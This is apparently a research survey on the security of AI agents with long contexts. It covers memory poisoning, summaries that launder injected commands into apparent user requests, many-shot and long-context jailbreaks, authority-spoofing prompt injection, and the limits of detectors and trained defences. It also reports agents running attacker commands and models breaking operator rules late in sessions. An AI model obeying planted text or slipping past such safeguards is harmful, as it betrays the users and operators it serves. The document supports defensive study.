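In this design, an attacker can harm other users because they share a memory. If each user has a separate one, the attacker must take over an account or get text into something that the victim's agent reads and decides to save. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that an earlier attack using saved text had to store the same text hundreds of times, which any system that deletes duplicates would prevent. But attacks through tool outputs can still work. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, found that without defences,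 poisoned memories moved the agents' answers towards the attacker's target in 55 to 67% of cases. Text saved from tool outputs or from other agents did more damage than text saved from users. Cleaning the memory reduced the rate to 27% overall and 37% at the hardest level.

Developers could reduce the risk by having agents save less, but the agents would lose some of the benefit of memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving a lot helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. The vendors' documents assign no authority to memories that software extracts automatically. That rule helps only if the stored note includes the source of its content.

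### Summaries that omit the source

Compaction can remove that information within a single session. Suppose the purchasing assistant reads on a supplier's web page that all price comparisons must also be sent to an outside address. The assistant does nothing at first. An hour later the context is full, and the software has a model summarise the work so far.

| Stage | Text in the context | Apparent source |
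|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | The web page's demand for a copy of every comparison | A tool |
| In the summary | "Requirement: send a copy to this address" | None |
| In the next request | The same line, inside a message tagged as the user's | The user |

The summary is accurate in that somebody did state this requirement. It could contain the same line if the employee herself had asked for the copy. If compaction produces the same summary from that history and from the one with the web page, no check that uses only the summary can distinguish them. The line also has the form of an instruction from the user, which the original web page did not.

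In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026), who works at the company Pixee, tested how often this happens in nine coding agents. The result depended on how the software passed the history to the summarising model. Five agents first flatten the history into a single string, in which ordinary words mark who wrote each part, so an imitation of the user's label in a file or web page looks the same as a real one. Their summaries attributed the attacker's text to the user 87 to 100% of the time. The other four keep each message's role in a separate field that outside text can't change, and their rate was zero. The planted command often survived in their summaries too, but it was attributed to a document.

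The web page in the purchasing example contained no imitation label. Dabirsiaghi considers this form of the attack, which relies only on the loss of the source, the weaker one. It failed against the four agents that kept roles separate.

Most of the tests used invented conversations, but with the agents' real summarising prompts and the real or reconstructed code for passing on the history. To test whether the false memory led to action, Dabirsiaghi gave the summary to a simple agent that could run commands without asking permission. After short conversations, the agent ran the attacker's command nearly every time. When the context was full, as it would be in practice, it did so about 20 to 40% of the time, even though the false approval still reached the summary every time. In a live test of one complete product, the attack worked about half the time, but never when the web page lacked the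 forged line. The agent was less likely to act if it had inspected the suspicious material before compaction and the summary retained what it found.

Telling the summarising model not to follow injected text stopped only 13 to 25% of the false attributions, because the model can do damage just by copying planted text that looks like a user request into the list of the user's requests. The software still has the genuine user messages when it receives the summary, so it can check the summary against them. A program that compared every claim about the user's wishes with those messages caught 77% of the false claims and wrongly downgraded 2% of the legitimate content. A simpler repair is to alter any imitation labels in outside text before flattening the history, or not to flatten it at all.

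Some developers ask for attribution in summaries. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces the summarising prompt of the agent OpenClaw, which tells the model to record who stated each fact or instruction and never to attribute it to someone else. If a user message has no recorded sender, the summary must leave it unattributed. This instruction is sensible, but the model can preserve only the sender information that the software supplies, and the approach works only if outsiders can't imitate the sender's label.

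### Rules that don't reach the model

The process that can turn a stranger's demand into a requirement can also remove a legitimate one. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, May 2026) examines the software that assembles an agent's context before each action, and distinguishes three ways a trusted rule can fail there. The software can cut the rule, or a summary can weaken it, for example from "delete files only if the check succeeds" to "clean up when appropriate". The rule can also survive intact but become attached to the wrong object, such as another customer's account. The study has the least evidence for this third failure.

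Santos-Grueiro took records of real agent runs, 1,672 moments from the framework AutoGen and 324 from the coding agent OpenHands, and calculated what would happen to a rule as the context filled up. The measure of pressure is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{tokens of ordinary material}}{\text{tokens available for it}}$$

so at $\rho = 2$ there is twice as much material as room. The table shows how often the rule survived.

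| Where the rule was, and how the software shortened history | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected system text (either system) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen history, keeping recent messages | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AutoGen history, keeping the beginning and end | 43% | 15% | 1% |
| AutoGen history, up to a token limit | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands history, dropping older events | 100% | 0% | 0% |
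| OpenHands history, summarising older events | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the last case the rule remained in a weakened form, which the study counts as a failure. The highest pressure in the original runs was 0.113, far below the level tested here, so the table shows how the software would behave under high pressure rather than how often rules disappear in practice.

Losing a rule had little measurable effect on behaviour. In 90 further runs with five commercial and open models, an unsafe tool was always available, and the software removed or damaged the rule in all 20 cases designed to make it do so. No model proposed an unsafe action in any run, though this may be because the tool descriptions still contained hints of the rule. In a separate comparison, models disclosed a secret field from a document in 4 of 24 runs without the rule and in none of 24 with it. Santos-Grueiro treats this as supplementary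 evidence because the comparison did not hold the assembling software fixed.

The most useful protection was a simple check, before the software calls the model, that all the applicable rules will fit. If they won't, the software stops. In 48 test cases, software that only tried to include every applicable rule went ahead with some missing in 25. With the check, it stopped in those 25 cases instead. A more elaborate design with labelled sources and a separate budget for rules showed no measured advantage over this check.

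A model can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. In a supplementary test with very small contexts, six commercial models proposed unsafe actions in 28.0% of runs when the software only cut old text, and in 13.7% when it repeated the exact rules at the end. Three small open models proposed unsafe actions more often with the rules repeated (34.5%) than without (25.0%). A separate program that checked each proposed action against the rules blocked all of the unsafe actions before they took effect.

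## What the length of the context does to safe behaviour

In Santos-Grueiro's tests, models sometimes broke rules that were still in their context. A common explanation for such failures is that long contexts make models less safe. That explanation covers several different situations, because a longer context may give the model more examples to copy, surround a request with more harmless text, or put more distance between a rule and the moment it applies. Real sessions usually combine all three. Many experiments do too, which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

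### More examples to copy

A language model can learn a task from examples in its context, without further training. If the context contains twenty invoices sorted into categories, the model will usually sort the next one the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it also works for behaviour that developers have trained a model to avoid. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a prompt with invented exchanges, or "shots", in which an assistant answered harmful questions. They ended the prompt with a harmful question for the model to answer. With five shots the attack did not work at all on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, but with 256 it worked consistently. The success rate was still rising at about 70,000 tokens, the length of the longest prompts they tried on harmful requests.

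The effect of adding shots followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ shots})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left-hand side measures how improbable the harmful reply is on average, and it would be zero if the reply were certain. $C$ sets how improbable the reply is when there are few shots, $\alpha$ sets how quickly that improbability falls as shots are added, and $K$ is the part that remains however many shots are added.

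If $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$ (invented numbers), each fourfold increase in shots halves the left-hand side. The typical probability of a harmful reply is then 0.7% with 4 shots, 8% with 16, 29% with 64 and 54% with 256, so a safety test that stopped at 4 shots would find very few harmful replies.

Anil and colleagues tried ordinary safety training and training on the attack itself. Both made the model more resistant at the start but left $\alpha$ about the same. In the invented example, doubling $C$ to 20 would cut the probability at 256 shots from 54% to 29%, but an attacker could get back to 54% by using 1,024 shots. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, says that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak". A lasting fix would have to lower $\alpha$ or raise $K$. With $K = 3$, for example, the typical probability could never exceed 5%.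 In one test, adding warnings before and after the prompt worked better than training, reducing the success rate of a 205-shot attack from 61% to 2%.

The researchers found similar curves when models learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples. If the same process causes both, it may be hard to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour this way without making it worse at learning useful behaviour. Larger models also learned faster from examples, so jailbreaking them tended to take fewer shots. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

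### Whether the examples have to be harmful

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) offers a theory of why examples add up. The model behaves as if it were judging, from everything in the context, whether to act in a harmful mode or a safe one. In simplified form,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{harmful mode})}{P(\text{safe mode})} = L_0 + \sum_i a_i - \sum_j b_j$$

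Here $L_0$ is the model's starting inclination, which safety training makes strongly negative. Each harmful example adds evidence $a_i$, and each harmless one subtracts $b_j$. On this theory, a context full of harmless examples should make the model safer.

Kim, Lee and colleagues had already reported the opposite in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025). They tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families on 50 harmful requests, placed after up to 128,000 tokens of other text. Harmless exchanges led to about as many harmful answers as harmful exchanges did, and to more in the Llama models. In the Llama models, meaningless "Lorem ipsum"-style text also led to at least as many harmful answers as harmful exchanges did. When the researchers filled the same space with about 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges, context length mattered more than the number of exchanges.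 They concluded that context length is the main cause and that attackers don't need harmful examples.

This claim is too strong, because most of the tests began with an instruction that was itself a jailbreak attempt. When the instruction was harmless, the models mostly resisted, and they failed mainly near the maximum length. The added text may therefore have strengthened an attack that was already there. With question-and-answer text, attacks typically succeeded often at 512 to 1,024 tokens, less often as the context grew, and more often again near the maximum length.

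Another result from Kim and colleagues suggests how both studies could be right. They tested Llama 3.1 8B as it was before Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In that version, harmful examples made attacks more successful and harmless ones did not, as the theory predicts. After the training, the model was more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported improving Llama 3.1's defences against many-shot attacks, so the finished model may have learned to treat a run of harmful exchanges as a warning sign, which harmless text would not contain. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the results better than the claim that content doesn't matter.

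### More harmless text around a request

To measure the effect of harmless text, an experiment should leave out the jailbreak instruction. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Refusals Fail*, using four models acting as agents. They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools and both harmful and harmless tasks. They chose the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions, so that failures would be more likely to reflect the padding than the difficulty of the work.

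The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Advertised window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to half that or less | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
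| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

The paper is inconsistent about how far Grok's refusal rate fell. Its abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while its results section describes a fall by half. In either case, Grok refused less often as the context grew, while GPT-4.1-nano refused more often. Both models also lost more than half of their performance by 100,000 tokens, a small fraction of their advertised context windows.

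This loss of ability makes the refusal rates hard to interpret. The harm an agent does depends on how often it attempts a harmful task and how well it carries out what it attempts:

$$\text{harm} = \text{share attempted} \times \text{success when attempted}$$

GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its former level. The share of those tasks it attempted dropped from about 95% to 60%, a factor of 0.63, and its score on harmless tasks halved. Multiplying 0.63 by 0.5 gives 0.32, so on this rough calculation the loss of ability reduced harm more than the extra refusals did. Grok refused less but did not become more dangerous at 200,000 tokens, because at that length it could not complete even harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the refusals had nothing to do with safety training. Some refusals came only after the agent had begun to use its tools,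 when it might already have done some of the harm.

In an ordinary session, earlier documents and tool outputs usually come before the request, so a test that puts random tokens after it is not very realistic. When the padding came first, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost ability more slowly. GPT-4.1-nano did best when the padding was passages of fiction and worst when it was other tasks, which perhaps competed with the real one.

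### Related text and unrelated text

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, found a clearer loss of safety when the harmless text was on the same subject as the harmful request. They used 80 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer served the harmful purpose. As the text grew longer, the success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The request's position in the text also affected the results.

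Mistral 7B refused less often as the text grew, but its rate of harmful answers fell slightly, from 58% to 54.5%, as it also became less able to help. The model would therefore look less safe in a test that counted only refusals and slightly safer in one that counted only harmful answers.

Unrelated text had much less effect on Llama 3.1 8B in this study, although Kim and colleagues had found meaningless text very effective on Llama 3.1 models. Their tests included a jailbreak instruction, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also arranged their prompts differently, so it is hard to be sure.

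In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used real documents instead of padding. They built 1,543 test cases, averaging 5,424 words, that each paired an unsafe request with web documents on the same subject. They gave 16 models the requests with and without the documents, and a group of language-model judges decided whether each answer was safe. Every model gave a smaller share of safe answers with the documents, and only the two Claude 3.5 models stayed above 55%.

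But the headline comparison exaggerates the drop. With the documents, a model had to answer safely both when the request came before them and when it came after, while without them it had to answer safely only once. The last column of the table shows what each model would have scored on the two-answer test if the documents had no effect and its two answers were independent.

| Model | Safe, request alone | Safe, with documents | Double test, no effect of documents (calculated) |
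|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 12.3% | 15.7% |

For GPT-4o, the calculation is $0.737^2 \approx 0.543$. A model's two answers to the same request are probably alike, so the scoring rule should lower its score by less than this column implies. Even if the rule had the full effect shown in the column, the documents would still have made four of the five models clearly less safe. The scoring rule could explain most of Mistral's drop.

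Lu and colleagues then varied the length for 200 of the cases, always keeping the paragraphs most relevant to the harmful subject. The two Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words, but further text made little difference. For the GPT models, the presence of relevant material seems to matter more than length. This fits An and colleagues' finding that retrieving even harmless Wikipedia passages made most models less safe.

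Harmless text can also make the classifiers that companies use to catch unsafe content miss more of it. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that detection of unsafe text fell from 76% to 25% as harmless filler lengthened the input from about 250 to 32,000 tokens. When the extra length came from repeating the unsafe text, detection fell only from about 85% to 68%, so dilution reduced detection more than length did. Longer inputs rarely made the classifiers flag safe text more often, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would not notice the problem.

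### More distance between a rule and its use

A company that deploys an agent usually gives it rules at the start and expects it to follow them throughout. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether agents do this in a simulated debugging session with no attacker. At the second turn, the agent read a policy file with eight rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked whether the report followed the rules. The study covered 12 models and 4,416 trials, but only four models have separate results for each rule.

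The table shows how often those four followed two of the rules, with 30 trials for each figure.

| Model | No bullet points: turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 | Incident number: turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 33% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 27% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 60% | 63% | 37% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

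Gamage concludes that as the context grows, models become less likely to obey prohibitions but keep following requirements. This would be worrying, because the most important security rules are prohibitions, such as never revealing a password. A company that only checked its agent's replies for the required incident number would also fail to notice that Mistral Large 3 had stopped following the rule against bullet points.

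There is little evidence for such a general conclusion. Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points, perhaps because they are a hard habit to suppress in a long report. The models nearly always obeyed the bans on headings, the first person and the word "however", even at turn 25, and only Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks fell substantially. Qwen also did badly on a requirement, ending its replies with the required closing tag in fewer than half of the trials at every depth.

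In-context learning is another possible explanation. Each reply that includes the incident number becomes an example for the next one, whereas a reply without bullet points contains nothing obvious to copy. Once the model has used a bulleted list, that list also becomes an example. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from that of distance. If in-context learning does contribute, the decay is partly a mild, accidental form of many-shot jailbreaking, in which the model copies its own earlier mistakes.

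The agent also read the rules from a file that the user told it to open with a tool, not from the system prompt. Their authority came from the user's instruction, so rules in the system prompt might last longer, although models' perception of text as "system" also fades with position. All eight rules concerned format, and nobody has yet shown that compliance with a rule about passwords declines at the same rate.

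In one condition, Gamage added 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens of text. Two models were also tested with neutral descriptions that were at least as long. In those models, the subject of the descriptions accounted for 62 to 100% of the additional failures. Yet across the whole study, the number of tokens predicted failures, while the number of turns did not. These results are hard to reconcile, and neither supports using the number of turns to measure risk.

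Gamage proposes repeating the rules at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral, or ending the session before it gets that long, but reports no test of either. The intervals are based on when a model breaks the bullet-point rule half the time, which is too late for a rule about passwords. With the cloud-tool descriptions in its context, Qwen broke the bullet-point rule in 90% of trials by turn 5. Santos-Grueiro's test with very small contexts comes closest to testing repetition, which helped the commercial models but not the small open ones.

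Other work from 2026 suggests that requirements can decay too. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a conversation in which GPT-5.4 was told not to recommend any product above $50 and recommended $349 headphones eight turns later, which looks like the decay of a prohibition. But Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a requirement six turns after being told to structure every response as a numbered list of exactly three items. These selected failures show that recent models can stop following both kinds of rule within a few turns, but not how often they do.

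Models may break a rule more often when it is missing from the context than when it is far back in it. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested seven models in long sessions with company policies, with and without compaction, which can remove rules from the context. Compaction raised violations of a rule against emailing outside addresses by 62 percentage points, and of a $100 spending limit by 43 points. It had little effect on rules that matched the models' safety training. If distance alone had caused the violations, the models would have broken the company rules nearly as often without compaction.

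### Whether longer is less safe on recent models

Longer contexts mostly do not make recent models respond less safely to openly harmful requests. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 100 such requests with no added text, with 16,000 added tokens and with 64,000. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100%, 96% and 95%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash, the main exception, fell from 100% to 72% and then 55%. The requests came from a well-known public collection that developers may have used in training, so less familiar requests might produce lower scores.

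The models did much worse when no passage stated the harmful aim and they had to infer it from pieces spread through the context. Fu and colleagues tried three versions of this test, each requiring a different kind of inference. Average safety was 52 to 60% with no added text, 40 to 46% at 16,000 tokens and about the same at 64,000. Most of the problem was therefore present before any text was added, and most of the further decline occurred by 16,000 tokens.

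The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the version that required the most inference, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of safe answers fell from 84% with no added text to 42% at 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.2's fell from 92% to 67% at 16,000 tokens but recovered to 78% at 64,000. Qwen3-Next's rose from 29% to 64%. The test counted any answer that did not fully serve the harmful aim as safe, so some of Qwen's improvement could come from failing to put the pieces together. Such failures can't explain the declines, because they would have counted as safe. The models were also good at reconstructing harmless aims from scattered pieces. Giving them more time to reason increased refusals, especially in longer contexts, but some unsafe answers remained.

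These tests used a single prompt, with no history of earlier compliance. Salmani and Lewis found the steep decline, which affected even the recent Gemma 4, in long conversations with a persistent attacker, so it can't be attributed to length alone.

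## Defences and how they hold up over a whole context

Developers can try to make a model ignore or spot planted text. They can also assume that the model will sometimes be misled, and restrict what it can do next. Many tests of these defences use short inputs. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, note that common benchmarks give the model tens to a few hundred tokens, while the purchasing assistant reads almost 60,000. A defence that catches a planted sentence in a short email may miss the same sentence in a long contract.

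### Training a model to ignore planted text

The easiest defences to add change only the prompt. The software can put delimiters, such as unusual brackets, around outside text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. It can also repeat the user's request after the outside text (the sandwich defence). Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, tried both on AgentDojo with three open models. Under the strongest of three standard attacks, undefended agents carried out the attacker's action in 22 to 30% of cases. Delimiters lowered this to between 13 and 25%, and repeating the request lowered it to between 12 and 17%. Repetition also helped two of the models complete more tasks when there was no attack, so it may be worth using even though some attacks still succeed. But neither defence removes the planted text from the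 context, and an attacker can imitate delimiters as well as role tags.

Training goes further. StruQ adds a new separator for data and trains the model to treat what follows it as data. *SecAlign* (2024) uses preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. Its successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), builds each pair from two ordinary tasks. It inserts the second task at a random position in the data for the first, using one of several styles of attack, and calls the result $x$. The better answer, $y_w$, is what the original model produces for the first task alone. The worse answer, $y_l$, is what it produces for the inserted task. Training then reduces

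$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The quantity shrinks as the good answer becomes more likely than under the original model and the bad answer becomes less likely. Because both answers come from the original model, training puts little pressure on the model to change anything except which task it performs. The trained model needs no extra computation when it runs.

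The inserted task is usually unrelated to the user's, so the model may learn to refuse unrelated tasks without learning to discount a planted sentence about the user's own task. Like IH-Challenge, this training teaches resistance through examples, and that resistance can be fragile. Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can get past many published defences by adapting to them.

### Detecting planted text and cutting it out

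A detector reads outside text before the model does and flags anything that looks like an injection. Many detectors are small classifiers. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) explains that these depend heavily on patterns from known attacks, such as the word "ignore", so they flag harmless text that contains those patterns and miss attacks that lack them. Another method, known-answer detection, gives a second model the outside text along with a test instruction whose answer is known. If the model fails to give that answer, the outside text has probably diverted it from the test instruction.

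If the software discards every file that a detector flags, an outsider can stop the purchasing assistant from reading an invoice by getting an injection into it, even if the detector is perfect. Rennervate, a system by Zhong and colleagues, tries to remove only the planted words. It uses the model's attention to each token to estimate whether that token belongs to an injected instruction. It then averages the estimates over neighbouring tokens, deletes the tokens it flags, and reports an attack if it finds a long enough run of them. The researchers report better results than 15 other defences. However, Rennervate needs access to the model's internal state, so developers who use a commercial model through an API cannot install it.

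Yu and colleagues pass the agent only the data it needs from a tool's output. Suppose the purchasing assistant opens an invoice to find the amount and the due date. Before the tool runs, the model lists those two fields, their formats and any limits on their values. A separate model call then extracts them from the result, and the agent sees only a sum and a date. A request for a copy of the price comparison fits neither field, so it is left out. When the agent needs a long passage, a second check tests whether the passage triggers a tool call when given to a model. If it does, the model deletes the words responsible.

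With parsing followed by this check, the strongest attack succeeded in at most 0.5% of cases on any of the three models. But the agents also completed far fewer tasks when nobody was attacking them.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With parsing | With parsing and the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 55% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 38% | 29% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84% | 64% | 45% |

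Much of the loss came from the check, which sometimes mistook normal data for a trigger and deleted it. Parsing alone kept the average success rate of attacks below 2%, so it looks like the better trade-off for many uses.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that parsing doesn't stop an attacker who supplies a false value in the right format. In the payment example, the parser would pass on the outsider's account number, because it looks like any other. The check would not help either, because the user did ask to pay the supplier.

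### What happens in long documents

Liu and colleagues built LongPIBench, published in August 2026, to test defences on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The four tasks are reviewing a scientific paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change and summarising an email thread. The researchers used GPT-5 to generate 100 cases for each task and also collected real documents, including rejected conference papers and Enron emails. Depending on the task, the attacker wants a paper score of 8 or 9 out of 9, a place on the shortlist, approval of the code, or a chosen link in the summary. The default attack is authority spoofing, in which the planted text is written to look as if it comes from someone in charge, such as the conference organisers.

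The table shows how nine detectors performed on the synthetic documents, averaged here over the four jobs. A false alarm is a harmless document that the detector flagged, and a miss is an attack that it did not flag.

| Detector | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0% | 44% |
| Attention Tracker | 36% | 11% |
| Prompt Guard | 1% | 60% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 71% | 1% |
| DataSentinel | 83% | 4% |
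| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 0% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding classifier | 0% | 100% |

The last four gave the same verdict on every document, so their verdicts were uninformative. PIShield had the lowest combined error, but it missed 85% of the attacks on email threads. In the AgentDojo tests by Yu and colleagues, the DeBERTa classifier cut the success of the strongest attack to between 4 and 6%, but the agents using it also completed far fewer harmless tasks. On LongPIBench it flagged nothing. The two tests differ in both length and attack, so they don't show which caused the change. But a developer who had chosen this detector based on the short test would have had no protection on the long one.

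Cutting a document into segments and checking each separately did not solve the problem. Smaller segments led to fewer misses but many more false alarms, because one flagged segment condemns the whole document. If a detector wrongly flags a fraction $p$ of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ segments is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The purchasing assistant's 59,560 tokens make 117 segments of 512 tokens. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments, it would raise a false alarm on 69% of harmless contexts of that size.

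Liu and colleagues also tested six defences meant to keep the model on its task. The table gives the share of the synthetic cases in which authority spoofing succeeded.

| Defence | Paper | Résumé | Email | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 98% | 93% |
| Delimiters | 100% | 100% | 90% | 93% |
| Repeating the task | 100% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| SecInfer (extra computation while answering) | 100% | 100% | 83% | 79% |
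| PromptLocate (finds and removes planted text) | 56% | 32% | 45% | 47% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 100% | 100% | 40% | 71% |

PromptLocate did best overall. It removes text only from documents that DataSentinel has flagged, but DataSentinel also flagged every harmless paper. PromptLocate would therefore look for text to delete in clean papers too, and the attack success rate does not measure any harm this does to their reviews.

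On real documents, the attack succeeded about 85% of the time against both Llama 3.1 8B and MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of it trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe. On real résumés, the attack succeeded every time against the trained model but only 42% of the time against the original. Liu and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for the stronger 70B version. The attack also succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5.6, a newer model, when no defences were added. Without any planted text, GPT-5.6 gave the answer the attacker wanted in 8% of cases.

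### How much of the failure is due to length

In the study, attacks against MetaSecAlign 8B succeeded 0 to 1% of the time on three short benchmarks and 78% of the time on LongPIBench. Liu and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate how well defences work, which is probably right, but this comparison can't establish it.

According to the paper, all these results come from the "combined attack", which joins several older tricks. But 78% matches the average of the trained model's four authority-spoofing results (100, 100, 40 and 71%), and the figures for the other defences also match their authority-spoofing averages. The long test may therefore have used a stronger attack than the short ones. Against undefended models, authority spoofing was often far more effective than the combined attack. On email summaries, it worked 68% of the time against GPT-4.1, compared with 2% for the combined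 attack.

The attacker's goal also differs. In AgentDojo, the attacker mainly wants the agent to use a tool that the user's task does not call for. In LongPIBench, the attacker wants to change a score that the model has to give anyway, and the attacker's text includes false claims about the paper's quality. A model trained to ignore unrelated tasks might still be swayed by text that looks like evidence for the task it was given.

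For the undefended baseline in this comparison, the study gives 97% for email and 94% for code, which are its results for Qwen3-8B. But MetaSecAlign 8B was made from Llama 3.1 8B, for which the study's results are 70% and 87%. With the Llama figures as the baseline, the training reduced the average on the synthetic documents from 89% to 78%, a smaller improvement than the published baseline average of 98% suggests.

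An experiment in the appendix comes closer to isolating length. Liu and colleagues kept the paper, model, system prompt and attack the same and, apart from a small adjustment to the instruction, changed only how much of the paper they supplied. The last row of the table gives the main authority-spoofing results for paper review, not the results of this experiment.

| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
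|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper, according to the appendix | 98% | 45% | 78% |
| Full paper, according to the main results | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The appendix's figures for the full paper repeat the averages over all four jobs, so they can't be results for paper review alone. The main results are a better guide, and they show a larger effect of length. With only the abstract, the attack succeeded against the undefended model 92% of the time but never against the trained one. The attack and its goal therefore couldn't defeat the training on their own, and something about the rest of the paper must have helped.

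This is good evidence that adding harmless text can undo a defence, at least for one small model and one task. The researchers tested nothing between two sections and a whole paper, so we don't know at what length the defence starts to fail. We also don't know why it fails. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may dilute whatever signal the defence relies on, or that the planted text may gain influence from its position. In code review, the attack on an undefended model succeeded 53% of the time when the planted text was on the first line and 87% when it was on the last.

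### Limiting what a misled model can do

Restrictions on actions do not depend on the model recognising an attack. Information-flow control, an old technique in computer security, attaches labels to data and checks them before anything important happens. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a system from Microsoft called FIDES. Each text has an integrity label, either trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$). Anything derived from several texts gets the most restrictive of their labels, so

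$$T \sqcup U = U$$

where $\sqcup$ is the operation that combines two labels. Ordinary software keeps track of the labels, and text in the context cannot change them.

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing assistant to pay a supplier's invoice, and the payment tool accepts only requests made in a trusted context.

| What enters the context | Its label | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
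| The employee's request | $T$ | $T$ |
| The invoice record, which only the accountants can edit | $T$ | $T$ |
| An outside email with a new account number | $U$ | $U$ |

The software allows the payment if the assistant requests it before reading the email, but afterwards blocks it until a person approves. This happens even if the email is honest, because the label records only that an outsider could have written it.

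A longer context doesn't weaken this check, because one untrusted sentence among 60,000 tokens changes the label just as it would in a short message. In a long session, though, the assistant will almost certainly have read something untrusted, and every payment after that needs approval. Compaction must not reset the label, so a summary has to inherit the most restrictive label of the text it replaces.

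A second kind of label records who may read a text. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one bid, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a comparison of the two. The software can then stop the assistant from sending the comparison to an outside address, even if a supplier's product sheet has led the model to try. In the policy Costa and colleagues describe, this protection applies even when the context is untrusted.

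To avoid marking the whole context untrusted, some systems keep outside text away from the model that plans the work. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. The planner sees only a variable name, such as "email 1", and can pass it to a tool without reading the contents. A second model, which has no tools, reads the contents when someone has to summarise them or extract a fact. A request to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague then takes three steps:

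1. The planner asks for the emails, and the software stores them in a variable.
2. The second model summarises them, and the software stores the summary in another variable.
3. The planner sends the second variable to the colleague whom the user named.

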